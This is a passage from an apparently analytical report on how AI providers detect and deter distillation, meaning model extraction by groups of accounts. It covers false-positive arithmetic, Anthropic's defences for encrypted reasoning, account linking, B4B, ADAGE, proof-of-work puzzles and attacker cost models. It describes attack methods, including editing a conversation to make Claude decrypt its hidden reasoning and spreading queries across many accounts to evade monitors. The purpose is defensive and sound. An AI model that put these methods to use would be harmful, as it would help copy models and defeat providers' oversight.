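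Shorter windows are also preferable because many accounts never fill a long one. In the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so a detector that requires 1,500 would never classify a typical account. The provider could instead combine several accounts' queries in one window, which works best if it can tell which accounts belong together.

Short windows give an honest customer more chances to be flagged by mistake. If false alarms occur independently in 0.3% of windows of either length, a customer who sends 15,000 queries has a 3% chance of at least one alarm over ten long windows, and a 36% chance over 150 windows of 100 queries each. In practice the alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same unusual customers, so fewer people would be affected, but some of them would be flagged constantly.

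Lowering the threshold also catches extractors sooner. When Liu and colleagues moved it from the 95th percentile to the 90th, detection at a 5% share rose from 74.4% to 83.6%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.0% to 1.6% of windows. By the calculation above, this cuts the attacker's yield from 101 answers per account to 90. That adds about a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each answer if an account costs $0.10, and about six cents if it costs $50. The extra wrongful blocks are therefore much harder to justify when accounts are cheap.

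### Why many flagged accounts are honest

Extractors are usually a small minority of a provider's customers, so even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than extractor accounts. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to extractors. A detector that catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones would flag 900 extractor accounts and 999 honest ones.

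In general, if π is the proportion of accounts that belong to extractors, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate per account, the proportion of flagged accounts that belong to extractors is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

The false positive rate has a large effect on the result:

| False positive rate, per account | Extractors flagged | Honest users flagged | Extractors among those flagged |
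|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.3% | 900 | 2,997 | 23% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

Catching more extractors helps much less. Even if the detector caught all 1,000 extractors while still flagging 0.1% of honest accounts, half of the flagged accounts would be honest.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on the number of extraction accounts, which changes over time. If a campaign as large as the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba put 25,000 extraction accounts among the million, the same detector would flag 22,500 of them and only 975 honest users, so 96% of its flags would be correct. A provider can therefore justify faster bans during a known campaign than at other times.

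When extractors are scarce, it makes sense to require a second check before closing an account. Suppose reviewers look at the 1,899 flagged accounts in the first example, confirm 95% of the extractors, and wrongly confirm 5% of the honest users. The provider then closes 855 extractors' accounts and about 50 honest ones. At 20 minutes per account, the review takes about 630 hours. Reviewers also need evidence the detector didn't use, such as payment records or internet addresses, because they may repeat its mistakes if they judge only the same queries.

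### Anthropic's October 2026 defences

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic described defences that mainly protect Claude's hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* groups them into three kinds: limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and penalties for persistent abusers. The penalties include account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

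The limits on reasoning address a weakness in how Claude's API handles conversations. The API returns the reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which a customer's software sends back with each new message so the model can continue from its earlier work. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user who edited the conversation before such a block could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The API now checks that everything before the block is unchanged and returns an error if it isn't. The developer can instead have the block removed, and the model then answers without it.

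This rule applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it found the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. Older accounts may now be worth more to an attacker who wants reasoning from those four models, and nobody can create more of them. The rule also covers customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so an attacker can't avoid it by switching to a cloud platform.

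A second rule makes bans more effective. On several models, only the account that created a thinking block, or an account linked to it, can use its reasoning. Previously, attackers who lost an account could continue working on their collected encrypted transcripts from a new one. Now, when they are banned, they lose any reasoning they haven't yet decrypted and also have to pay for a new account.

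Some of the burden falls on honest developers. They may need to change software that shortens long conversations, inserts reminders or changes the available tools partway through. Removing thinking blocks can also make the model produce significantly more text, which the customer pays for.

The classifier examines requests for signs of attempted extraction. The Straits Times reports Anthropic's claim that its safety system is about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune specifies whether that rate is per account or per request. If it is per account, a provider with 999,000 honest customers would wrongly flag up to 999 of them. If it is per request, which seems more likely for a classifier that blocks requests, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests could expect up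 to one wrongful block. At exactly 0.1%, 63% of such customers would have at least one, so banning an account after a single blocked request would be a bad policy.

Clubic reports that since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when Claude produces no answer. This affects an attacker far more than an honest customer. If only one attempt in 500 succeeds, the attacker pays for 500 attempts to get one answer, while an honest customer with one wrongful block per 1,000 requests pays about 0.1% more per answer. But the charge doesn't deter an attacker who uses a stolen card or somebody else's API key.

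Anthropic says these defences cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted by 90 to 99%. It also says it banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of a campaign's start. Anthropic measured the fall itself and could count only the extraction it recognised. Clubic adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will work against new methods.

These figures don't separate the effect of the bans on the fall from that of the other defences. The Straits Times credits the safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. OpenAI's internal tests suggest that these safeguards can have a very large effect without any bans, as the success rate of such attempts fell to 0.2%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes automated attacks on reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt, so the result didn't depend on how many accounts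 the attackers had. The account bans may therefore have contributed relatively little to Anthropic's result.

Anthropic could learn more by comparing accounts created shortly before and shortly after August 31 on the four models where the new rule depends on that date. If suspected extractors with older accounts still obtained far more reasoning than those with newer ones, the rule probably caused much of the fall. The comparison would be imperfect, because attackers who noticed the difference would buy older accounts.

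An attacker who can't collect reasoning tokens can still train on final answers, and Javaheri and colleagues obtained equivalent gains in reasoning without the full hidden traces. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, even if they significantly raise its cost or make the copies much worse. This claim seems more plausible for a large developer than for a small team with a budget of $1,000.

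### What to do with a flagged account

Banning an account immediately leaves the attacker with the fewest exchanges. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each account made about 850 exchanges a day, so closing an account within two hours of its first query would have limited it to about 70. At that rate, collecting 28.8 million exchanges would take around 400,000 accounts instead of almost 25,000. But fast bans also help the attacker learn what triggers them. If an account closes minutes after a new kind of query, the attacker can try something different from another account, which may cost only ten cents. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic calls these pools of accounts "hydra clusters", because replacement accounts can take over after a ban.

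With a delayed ban, the provider keeps watching the flagged accounts and later closes them all together. This makes it harder for the attacker to work out which behaviour gave them away, and it gives the provider time to find other accounts in the same pool. But the attacker could extract a great deal of data during the delay. More than 3,500 accounts making about 850 exchanges a day would collect almost 21 million in a week, over 70% of what Anthropic counted for that entire campaign.

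A rate cap reduces this loss without closing the accounts. If the provider limited each of those accounts to 100 exchanges a day, the pool would collect 350,000 a day instead of nearly 3 million. An honest person who normally sends 30 queries a day wouldn't notice the cap, but a company whose product depends on the API would. The provider should therefore set the cap in proportion to the customer's established use, or contact the company first. A cap only delays an attacker who has no deadline, so it works better as a temporary measure during an investigation.

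The provider could use that time to ask for verification again. The abusive users whom Thomas and colleagues studied soon lost access to their phone numbers, so many attackers would struggle to receive a second code. For most customers, it would be a small nuisance. If 95% of honest users and 20% of extractors passed the new check, the provider would close 720 extractors' accounts and about 50 honest ones among those flagged in the earlier example. Asking again doesn't help much against a relay that can easily reach the people who opened its accounts.

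A stolen API key calls for a different response, because the account belongs to a real customer. The provider should cancel the key and help the customer replace it. Closing the account would punish the customer and do no more to the attacker than cancelling the key.

Wrongful bans will still happen, so customers need a way to appeal. Liu and colleagues recommend human review of enforcement decisions and a clear appeals process. The reviewer should see the evidence behind the flag and be able to restore the account quickly, since a small company could lose its own customers while it waits. Extractors can appeal too, so a convincing letter shouldn't be enough to restore an account. Evidence of a working product, or a named contact at an established organisation, is harder for them to supply in bulk.

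Successful appeals undercount wrongful bans, because many people won't bother to appeal. If the provider banned all 1,899 flagged accounts and only 300 of the 999 honest users appealed, it might conclude that 16% of its bans were wrong, when the true figure was 53%. Reviewing a random sample of banned accounts would give a better estimate.

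## Limiting what an attacker gains from many accounts

When a provider judges each account separately, an attacker can avoid bans by using more accounts and sending fewer queries from each. Suppose accounts cost $5 each, the provider closes any account that sends 1,500 suspicious queries in a month, and the attacker wants 100,000 answers a month. An attacker who uses each account until it is closed needs 67 accounts and loses 66 of them every month, so replacing them costs $330 a month. An attacker who sends 1,000 queries from each of 100 accounts loses none and can reuse them every month, so he spends $500 once.

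*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested monitors on campaigns that used many accounts, each with an ordinary volume of queries. Monitors that assessed accounts one at a time caught essentially none of the campaigns. A monitor that assessed accounts together caught the campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks on held-out data, with about 2% false alarms.

Besides judging accounts jointly, a provider can give each account answers that are inconsistent with those given to other accounts, or charge for each query regardless of which account sends it.

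### Linking accounts

The provider links accounts by comparing their payment cards, devices, network addresses, request times and prompts. It groups accounts that share something unusual and applies its limits to each group's total usage.

If the provider in the example links all 100 accounts, their combined total reaches 1,500 queries after 15 each. When it closes them, the attacker has paid $500 for 1,500 answers, or 33 cents per answer instead of half a cent. But the provider has to link almost all the accounts to keep the price per answer that high. If it links only 60, those 60 send 25 queries each before it closes them, while the other 40 send 1,000 each by the end of the month. The attacker then has 41,500 answers at 1.2 cents each.

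A link between two accounts is stronger evidence that they are related when few honest customers would share it. Two accounts with the same card are probably related, unlike two accounts on the same mobile network. An attacker can avoid the card link by using a separate card for every account, but that raises the price of each account.

Request times are harder to disguise. An attacker with many accounts needs a program, called a dispatcher, that decides which account sends each request. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) looks for signs of a dispatcher in when each account's requests start and its answers finish. For example, if the dispatcher sends a new request from the next account whenever an answer arrives, one account's requests will keep starting just after another's answers finish. The attacker could add random delays, but this would slow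 the campaign.

Timing can show that one program controls several accounts, but not what the program is for. The same paper notes that users of open-source chat software ask for a feature that switches between accounts to avoid request limits. These users may be breaking the provider's rules, but they aren't necessarily copying the model.

Providers can use prompts to link accounts that share no card, device or network. The monitor in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* checks whether accounts change topic together, after allowing for how specialised each account is. Ten accounts that always ask about chemistry might belong to ten chemists, but it would be odd if they all switched to contract law in the same week. When attackers padded their queries with other material, the monitor still caught campaigns in 50 to 96% of weeks.

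The provider should look for different patterns depending on what the attacker is copying. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) simulates a campaign in which many accounts divide up a subject and gradually cover all of it. Each account might look like a specialist's, so the breadth would show only in the group's combined queries. The paper contrasts this with campaigns that collect long chains of actions with software tools, using queries that vary very little. A monitor that looks for broad coverage could miss those campaigns, and Anthropic says agentic work is one of the main abilities Chinese developers targeted.

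### Measuring what a group has learned

Researchers were trying to measure joint extraction before the large campaigns against language models. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) proposed a monitor that estimates how much of a model its users could together reconstruct from the answers they have received. The monitor bases this estimate either on how much information the answers contain about the model or on how much of the range of possible inputs the queries cover.

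Both methods work for groups as well as individuals. But with 10,000 users, there are about 3 × 10³³ possible groups of ten, far too many to check. The monitor therefore uses a greedy algorithm, which builds a group one user at a time, always adding the user who contributes the most new information. Suppose one user has covered 40% of the inputs, a second has covered 35%, all within the first user's 40%, and a third has covered a different 20%. The algorithm picks the first user and then the third, because the second adds nothing new.

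The researchers tested the monitor on decision trees, neural networks and the commercial service BigML, and *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* reports that it needed little computation. But Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *FDINET* that keeping a separate imitation model for each client took a lot of computation, and that the monitor gave honest clients high scores because they learn a lot about the model too. They were promoting a rival method, but their second objection is even more serious when the monitor is applied to groups, because ten honest customers with very different interests could easily be the ten who have jointly learned the most. The monitor shows what clients could achieve if they cooperated, so the provider needs other evidence that they are cooperating.

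FDINet, Yao and colleagues' own method, looks for that evidence in the queries. It works on image classifiers:

1. The provider chooses typical training images from each category, such as 100 pictures of aeroplanes.
2. When a client sends an image that the model labels as an aeroplane, FDINet measures how far it is from each of the 100 pictures at five stages of the model's processing. This gives 500 distances.
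3. FDINet compares the distances from two clients' queries with a statistical test. If the test finds no significant difference, FDINet treats the clients as colluders.

This works because images chosen by the same extraction method tend to have similar distances. Yao and colleagues report that FDINet identified colluders with over 91% accuracy in a simulation with 100 clients, of whom 2 to 20 were colluding.

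That figure is hard to interpret because the formula could cover either all pairs of clients or only pairs of colluders. A hundred clients make 4,950 pairs, and 20 colluders account for 190 of them, so if the figure covers all pairs, a detector that never linked any clients would score at least 96%. If it covers only pairs of colluders, it doesn't measure how often honest clients are wrongly linked. FDINet does screen out clients who look honest before it compares the rest, which should reduce wrongful links.

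Each simulated client also sent 50,000 queries, about 75 times the average for the accounts Anthropic disclosed in February. With much shorter histories, the test would often fail to find a difference between unrelated clients, so FDINet would link them. FDINet also had trouble separating two attacks that drew on the same public images. This hardly matters when both clients are attackers, but two students who download the same dataset for a project might also look like colluders.

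### Offices, universities and resellers

Adding up a group's queries is unfair to large groups. A university with 2,000 student accounts on one network would exceed a limit of 1,500 suspicious queries a month if each student sent just one. Dividing the total by the number of accounts would fix this, but it would again let an attacker stay under the limit by spreading queries over enough accounts.

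Coordination is a better test. Law and biology students normally ask about different things at different times, whereas accounts in an extraction campaign may work through one list of prompts. But if a lecturer sets an assignment, 200 students might send almost the same prompt on the same evening. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* acknowledges that its monitor detects coordinated changes of topic rather than extraction itself, and that a customer who uses ten accounts to benchmark a model looks like an attacker.

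Legitimate resellers are especially hard to tell apart from relays, because a company that builds a writing assistant on someone else's model may also send requests from thousands of people through a handful of accounts. The provider can distinguish them more easily by their contracts than by their traffic. It can ask resellers to register, verify who owns them, and compare each one's current use with its past use.

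For other groups, the provider should require at least two unrelated kinds of link, such as a shared card and matching request times, before acting against every member. Chains of weak links are particularly risky. If one student shares a network with a thousand others and once paid with an extractor's card, a poorly designed system could connect the whole university to the extraction campaign. Weak links justify looking more closely at a group's members, and perhaps slowing down the most suspicious ones, but not banning them all.

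### Giving each account different answers

Linking requires the provider to work out which accounts belong together. Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* by making one account's answers hard to combine with another's. Their defence protects encoders, models that turn an input into a long list of numbers called a representation. One of the encoders they tested produces 2,048 numbers for each image. Customers use these numbers to train their own small models, for example to sort photographs into categories.

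B4B first measures how varied the representations returned to each account are. It uses a hashing method that sorts them into 4,096 buckets, with similar representations in the same bucket. A customer with one task tends to fill few buckets, and the ordinary tasks in the tests filled less than 30% of them after 50,000 queries. Someone copying the whole encoder needs much more variety, and about 100,000 images from ImageNet, a large and varied collection, filled around 80%.

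B4B then adds random noise to each representation. If an account has filled a fraction E of the buckets, the standard deviation of the noise is

σ = λ × (exp(ln(α/λ) × E/β) − 1).

Here α is the amount of noise the provider wants at a coverage of β, and λ keeps the noise low below that coverage. Dubiński and colleagues chose α = 1, β = 0.8 and λ = 0.000001. At 30% coverage σ is about 0.0002, which is negligible. It rises to 0.03 at 60% and 0.5 at 76%. In their tests, noise of 0.5 was enough to make the customer's own model no better than guessing.

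An attacker could defeat the part of B4B described so far by opening several accounts and using each for a narrow range of images. B4B therefore also transforms the representations differently for each account. A very simple transformation would reorder the numbers. If the encoder produces (3, 7, 1) for an image, one account might always receive (7, 1, 3) and another (1, 3, 7). An honest customer's small model works equally well with either order, as long as the order stays the same, but an attacker who combines the two accounts' answers gets inconsistent training data.

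The attacker can try to undo this by sending the same images through both accounts and training a translator from one account's numbers to the other's. This uses up queries, and the translation is imperfect. The table gives accuracy on a test of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing is right 10% of the time. Without a defence, splitting the queries between accounts would make no difference, so the undefended figure for 100,000 queries also applies to the pools.

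| User | Queries | Accuracy without B4B | Accuracy with B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | Whole dataset | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Attacker with one account | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Attacker with one account | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Attacker with two accounts | 50,000 each | 68.1% | 39.6% |
| Attacker with six accounts | 16,700 each | 68.1% | 26.6% |

Splitting the 100,000 queries across two accounts gives the attacker a much better copy than sending them all through one, but the copy is still poor. Adding more accounts made the copy worse on this test, but on photographs of house numbers the copy scored 29.6% with five accounts and 23.4% with two.

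Dubiński and colleagues consider several ways an attacker could organise a pool of accounts. If one account sends images from all the others' subjects, to help translate between the accounts, it fills too many buckets and receives noisy answers. If each account overlaps only with the next, no account stands out, but errors accumulate as the attacker translates along the chain. If every account sends a shared set of images as well as its own, the shared images increase every account's coverage.

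"Bucks for Buckets" (B4B) concludes that using ten accounts would leave an attacker with no usable data. But the attacker in its test had only 100,000 queries in total and spent 10,000 per account on learning to translate between the accounts' outputs, so ten accounts used up all the queries. An attacker who sent 50,000 queries from each of ten accounts would still have 40,000 left on each. B4B would make that attack more expensive, but the test doesn't show that the attack would fail.

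Honest customers with broad needs could also suffer. An image-search company might legitimately fill most of the buckets. Search depends on the distances between representations. Shuffling preserves those distances, but some of B4B's other transformations don't. A customer who moved to a new account would have to process their old images again, because the new account's representations wouldn't match the old ones.

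### Does pooling really cost a thousand times as much?

Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026), in *ADAGE*, adapted this defence to graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected things, such as research papers that cite each other. Instead of buckets, ADAGE uses communities, which are clusters of closely connected items in the model's training data. The more communities an account's queries touch, the more ADAGE distorts its answers. If the model returns categories, ADAGE gives a wrong one with probability

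ρ = 1/(1 + exp(η(1 − 2τ))),

where τ is the fraction of communities the account has touched and η is 10. At 20% coverage about 1 answer in 400 is wrong, at 50% half of them are, and at 80% nearly all are.

When the model returns representations, ADAGE also gives each account its own transformation. Xu and colleagues measured how long an attacker would need to translate the accounts' answers, and how accurate the resulting copy would be:

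| Accounts | Computing time for translation | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 hours | 53.8% |
| 5 | 2.12 hours | 59.5% |
| 10 | 4.28 hours | 66.8% |
| 20 | 6.15 hours | 70.7% |

They report that pooling took 0.90 hours with two accounts and 6.15 hours with twenty, or about 162 and 1,107 times as much computation as training a model from scratch. The multiples are so large mainly because the model was tiny. These figures imply that it took only about 20 seconds to train. Six hours on one computer might cost a few dollars. For a model that costs millions to train, the same translation work would be a trivial fraction of the training cost, though translation would probably also take longer for a larger model.

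The comparison also assumes that the attacker could train a model from scratch. Many attackers copy a model because they don't have the owner's training data, so they can't choose the 20-second option.

The accuracy results are less encouraging for the defender. Xu and colleagues describe the improvement from adding accounts as marginal, but the copy was 17 percentage points more accurate with 20 accounts than with two. With one account, the attacker's copy reached only 32.0% accuracy against ADAGE, and 87.3% without it. In this test, a large pool of accounts therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost to the defence. The attacker needed more queries, however, because the translation worked well only when the attacker sent at least 80% of the available items, compared with 25% in the single-account test.

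### Why text is different

Per-account transformations suit representations because customers don't need the individual numbers to mean anything, but a category or a sentence has to mean the same thing to every customer. If a provider shuffled the words of an answer differently for each account, honest customers couldn't read it. For the same reason, ADAGE's transformations don't cover models that return categories.

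A provider could vary the style of its text between accounts, but this would probably do little harm to a surrogate. Language models already learn from text by many different writers, so an attacker wouldn't need to convert the text to a single style before combining it. There may be subtler methods. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* proposes a defence for language models that explicitly considers attackers with many accounts.

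Anthropic's rule that ties encrypted reasoning to the account that created it may be the closest practical equivalent, but an attacker can still pool the visible answers across accounts.

Providers of text models that also sell representations, which customers use for search and classification, could use B4B to protect the encoder that produces them. Dubiński and colleagues name OpenAI and Cohere among the companies that offer encoders. Using B4B on the encoder wouldn't protect a provider's chatbot.

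### Charging for each query

Charging for each query, in money or computation, can remove the advantage of having many accounts even if the provider never identifies them. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) propose requiring a customer's computer to solve a puzzle before the customer can read an answer.

The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any text into a seemingly random string of zeros and ones. The provider sends a piece of text, and the customer's computer tries adding different endings to it until the hash starts with k zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The provider can check the solution by computing one hash.

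The difficulty depends on how much the customer's queries reveal. To estimate this, the provider divides its training data among 50 or 250 separate models, called teachers, and has them vote on the answer to each query. The answer reveals little about any particular part of the data if nearly all the teachers agree, and more if they are divided. Suppose 250 teachers choose between two categories, and the provider adds random noise to the vote, using the noise setting of 10 from Dziedzic and colleagues. The noise will almost never change the outcome of a 240 to 10 vote, but it has about a 24% chance of changing the outcome of a 130 to 120 vote, so the second query counts as revealing much more.

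In the version that Dziedzic and colleagues tested, the provider adds up these costs for each account and compares the total with what an honest customer would have reached after the same number of queries. The puzzles become much harder as the difference grows. These are their results for a model that classifies small photographs:

| Who sent the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
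|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Attacker with unrelated photographs | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Attacker with artificial images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Attacker with suitable photographs | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

The honest customer waits 23% longer, well within the researchers' limit of twice the original time. The attacker with unrelated photographs needs about 160 times as long. But the last attacker has photographs of the right kind and a training method that also learns from unlabelled ones. This attacker makes the best copy and is slowed no more than the honest customer, because the puzzle penalises unusual queries and the attacker doesn't need any.

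Computing time can also be cheap. If an hour on one processor costs five cents, the 6.6 hours of puzzles cost 33 cents. The attacker can spread the puzzles over many processors to finish sooner. A provider could make every puzzle harder, but honest customers would wait longer too, especially those with slow computers.

The tested version keeps a separate running total for each account, so an attacker can still reduce the work by splitting queries across accounts. Suppose an account's first query takes 1 second of work and each later query takes 1 second more than the one before. A hundred queries from one account would take 5,050 seconds. Ten accounts with ten queries each would take 550 seconds, and a hundred accounts with one query each would take 100 seconds.

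Dziedzic and colleagues therefore suggest a stateless version, which sets the puzzle's difficulty from the query alone, not the account's history. If each query's puzzle takes 20 seconds, a hundred queries take 2,000 seconds in total, however many accounts the attacker uses. They left building and testing this version to future work.

Ignoring the history is a serious weakness because single extraction queries often look ordinary, as Liu and colleagues' tests showed. If a stateless charge can't distinguish them from legitimate queries, it rises for everyone. The teachers would also be hard to use with language models, since a provider can't train 50 versions of its largest model just to set a charge, and open-ended answers have no short list of categories to vote on.

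Ordinary API pricing already works like a stateless charge because a token costs the same through any account, but free credit and flat monthly subscriptions don't. For a text provider, reducing free credit and the usage included in subscriptions may be more useful than adding puzzles, though it would also make the model harder for students and small companies to try.

### Choosing between them

| Defence | What it assumes | Main burden on honest users | Where it fits |
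|---|---|---|---|
| Linking accounts | The attacker's accounts share detectable traits | Wrongful grouping of people who share a network, card or task | Any model, including text |
| Different answers for each account | Customers can use transformed answers, and translating between accounts is expensive | Noise for customers with broad needs, and trouble moving between accounts | Models that return representations |
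| Stateless charge per query | The provider can price a query without knowing the account's history | A higher price or a longer wait for everyone | Classifiers for puzzles that follow information cost; any model for a flat fee |

Linking accounts is the most practical choice for a text provider, but it works worst against an attacker who pays for separate cards, devices and networks. A charge per query still applies to that attacker, so the two defences work well together. An encoder provider can also add per-account transformations, which took less than a ten-thousandth of a second per answer in ADAGE. These need to be combined with a limit on each account, because a transformation doesn't stop an attacker who can collect everything through a single account.

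## Adding up the cost of a whole campaign

An attacker pays for queries as well as accounts, and with a large language model the queries usually cost more. Let Q be the number of useful answers the attacker needs, q the number each account yields before the provider blocks it, a the account price, and p the price of one answer. The attacker needs Q/q accounts, rounded up, so the total cost is

C = ⌈Q/q⌉ × a + Q × p + L + D − F − R.

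The other four terms are usually harder to estimate:

- L is labour, such as the engineers who run the accounts and check the answers.
- D is the cost of delay, for example the sales an attacker loses because bans postponed the finished copy.
- F is the free credit that comes with new accounts, to the extent that the attacker can spend it before a ban.
- R is income from reselling access to other people.

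The price p covers everything the attacker spends on queries to get one useful answer. If the attacker hides each extraction query among 19 ordinary ones, p is the price of 20 queries. Any charges for blocked requests also count towards p.

*Gaming Consensus* (2026) adds up similar costs for people who use fake accounts to manipulate votes in crowdsourced fact-checking. The accounts cost orders of magnitude more than training a model or casting the votes. The paper assumes constant prices for a few dozen accounts, and warns that at a larger scale bulk discounts on phone numbers could lower the price per account, while the effort of avoiding detection could raise it. The same caution applies to extraction, but there the answers can make up a larger share of the total cost, because an account may buy hundreds of long ones before the provider closes it, while a vote costs almost nothing to cast.

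### The break-even rule

Leaving out the last four terms and the rounding, dividing the total by Q gives the cost of one answer:

a/q + p.

The accounts cost as much as the queries when a/q equals p, which means when

a = qp.

The price of an account matters only when it is at least comparable with the product qp, the amount one account spends on queries before the provider blocks it. If qp is $16, a ten-cent account adds less than 1% to the attacker's bill, a $16 account doubles it, and a $160 account multiplies it by 11.

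The cost multiplier is the attacker's cheapest total cost with the defence divided by the cheapest total cost without it, for a copy of the same quality. If one account would be enough without the defence, and its price is negligible, the multiplier is

(a/q + p) / p = 1 + a/(qp).

The multiplier does not depend on Q, so a check raises the cost of a small campaign and a large one by the same proportion. Blocking accounts twice as fast has the same effect as doubling their price, because the multiplier depends on a and q only through their ratio.

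### A campaign on the scale of February 2026

The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 are large enough to test the rule on, though the calculation needs several assumptions:

- The attacker needs 16 million answers and every exchange supplies one, although some of the real exchanges had other uses.
- Each account lasts for 667 exchanges, the February average, although that is only a rough guide to when Anthropic blocked them.
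- Each exchange uses 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.
- The attacker pays the full price for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Pricing* put at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in November 2026. The real campaigns used earlier models.

A query then costs $0.004 for the input and $0.02 for the output, or $0.024. All 16 million queries cost $384,000, which is $16 per account before the provider blocks it. The table adds the cost of the accounts, using the price of American phone codes and the old asking price for a forged document from the earlier section on account prices.

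| Defence | Accounts | Account price | Cost of accounts | Total cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code | 24,000 | $0.26 | $6,240 | $390,240 | 1.02 |
| Phone code, blocking ten times sooner | 240,000 | $0.26 | $62,400 | $446,400 | 1.16 |
| Identity document, one account each | 24,000 | $200 | $4.8 million | $5.18 million | 13.5 |
| Identity document, four accounts each | 24,000 | $50 | $1.2 million | $1.58 million | 4.1 |
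| Person paid to pass the identity check | 24,000 | $10 | $240,000 | $624,000 | 1.6 |

The phone check adds 1.6% to the cost of the queries. Even with much faster blocking, it adds only 16%, which would hardly deter a company that can spend $384,000. The document check multiplies the total by 13.5, but only if the attacker has no cheaper way to pass. An attacker who can pay real people $10 each won't buy $200 forgeries, and the check then raises the total by about 60%.

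Labour could easily cost more than the phone codes. If two engineers work on the campaign for two months at $10,000 a month each, they cost $40,000, more than six times as much as the 24,000 codes. Delay might cost a company in a hurry even more. If each day is worth $10,000 to the attacker, a wave of bans that stops work for a week costs $70,000.

### How the result changes with the number of exchanges per account

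The next table applies the break-even rule to the averages for other campaigns. It shows the account price that would double the cost of the queries, still at $0.024 per exchange. The counts for Zhipu and Moonshot come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), and those for the July campaign against OpenAI from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

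| Traffic | Exchanges per account | Account price that doubles the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to extract OpenAI's reasoning, July | 4 | $0.10 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 56 | $1.34 |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | 667 | $16 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 1,150 | $28 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 2,800 | $68 |

A $0.26 phone code would more than triple the bill in the first row but add 0.4% to the bill in the last. The first row is the least certain because OpenAI counted only the 16,000 requests that used an extraction pattern, and the more than 4,000 users who sent them may have sent many others. OpenAI also wasn't sure that a single party was behind them all.

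Phone checks can therefore be worth having if the provider blocks accounts after a few queries. They can also protect cheap models, though the model most worth copying is usually expensive. On Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, the same 667 exchanges would cost $0.40, so a $0.26 verification code would add 65%.

### How it changes with the length of the answers

The assumption of 2,000 tokens per exchange may be much too low. Infobae reports that Alibaba's operators added an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning can be far longer than the answer. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, assumed that the February exchanges used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, or 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax together.

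He didn't say how the tokens divide between input and output, and the split greatly affects the cost. In a long programming task, most of the input repeats earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic can store that text and charge much less to read it again, $0.20 per million tokens on Opus 5.5. It also offers a 50% discount to customers who submit requests in batches and can wait for the answers.

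| Each exchange | Query price | All queries | Spent per account | Multiplier with a $200 document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in, 1,000 out, in batches | $0.012 | $192,000 | $8 | 26 |
| 1,000 in, 1,000 out | $0.024 | $384,000 | $16 | 13.5 |
| 24,000 in, of which 23,000 stored, and 1,000 out | $0.029 | $458,000 | $19 | 11.5 |
| 5,000 in, 5,000 out | $0.12 | $1.92 million | $80 | 3.5 |
| 12,500 in, 12,500 out | $0.30 | $4.8 million | $200 | 2.0 |

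With the longest exchanges, an account spends $200 before the provider blocks it, so even an unshared $200 document only doubles the attacker's bill. A provider that sells long answers could decide when to block an account by counting tokens instead of queries. If it blocked each account after $16 of spending, the multiplier would again be 13.5, regardless of the length of each exchange.

Writing good prompts also costs money, which is one reason Libon and colleagues separate the attacker's data budget from the query budget. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert says that the prompts are now often the hardest part, and that a dataset for the first stage of fine-tuning has had on the order of a million prompts.

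Suppose an attacker needs only a million answers and each prompt costs $1 to produce. The queries cost $24,000, the prompts $1 million, and 1,500 unshared documents $300,000. The document check raises the total by only 29%. If the queries were the only other expense, it would raise the total by a factor of 13.5. A provider that ignores the attacker's other expenses will therefore overestimate the effect of its check.

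### Free credit, flat fees and stolen cards

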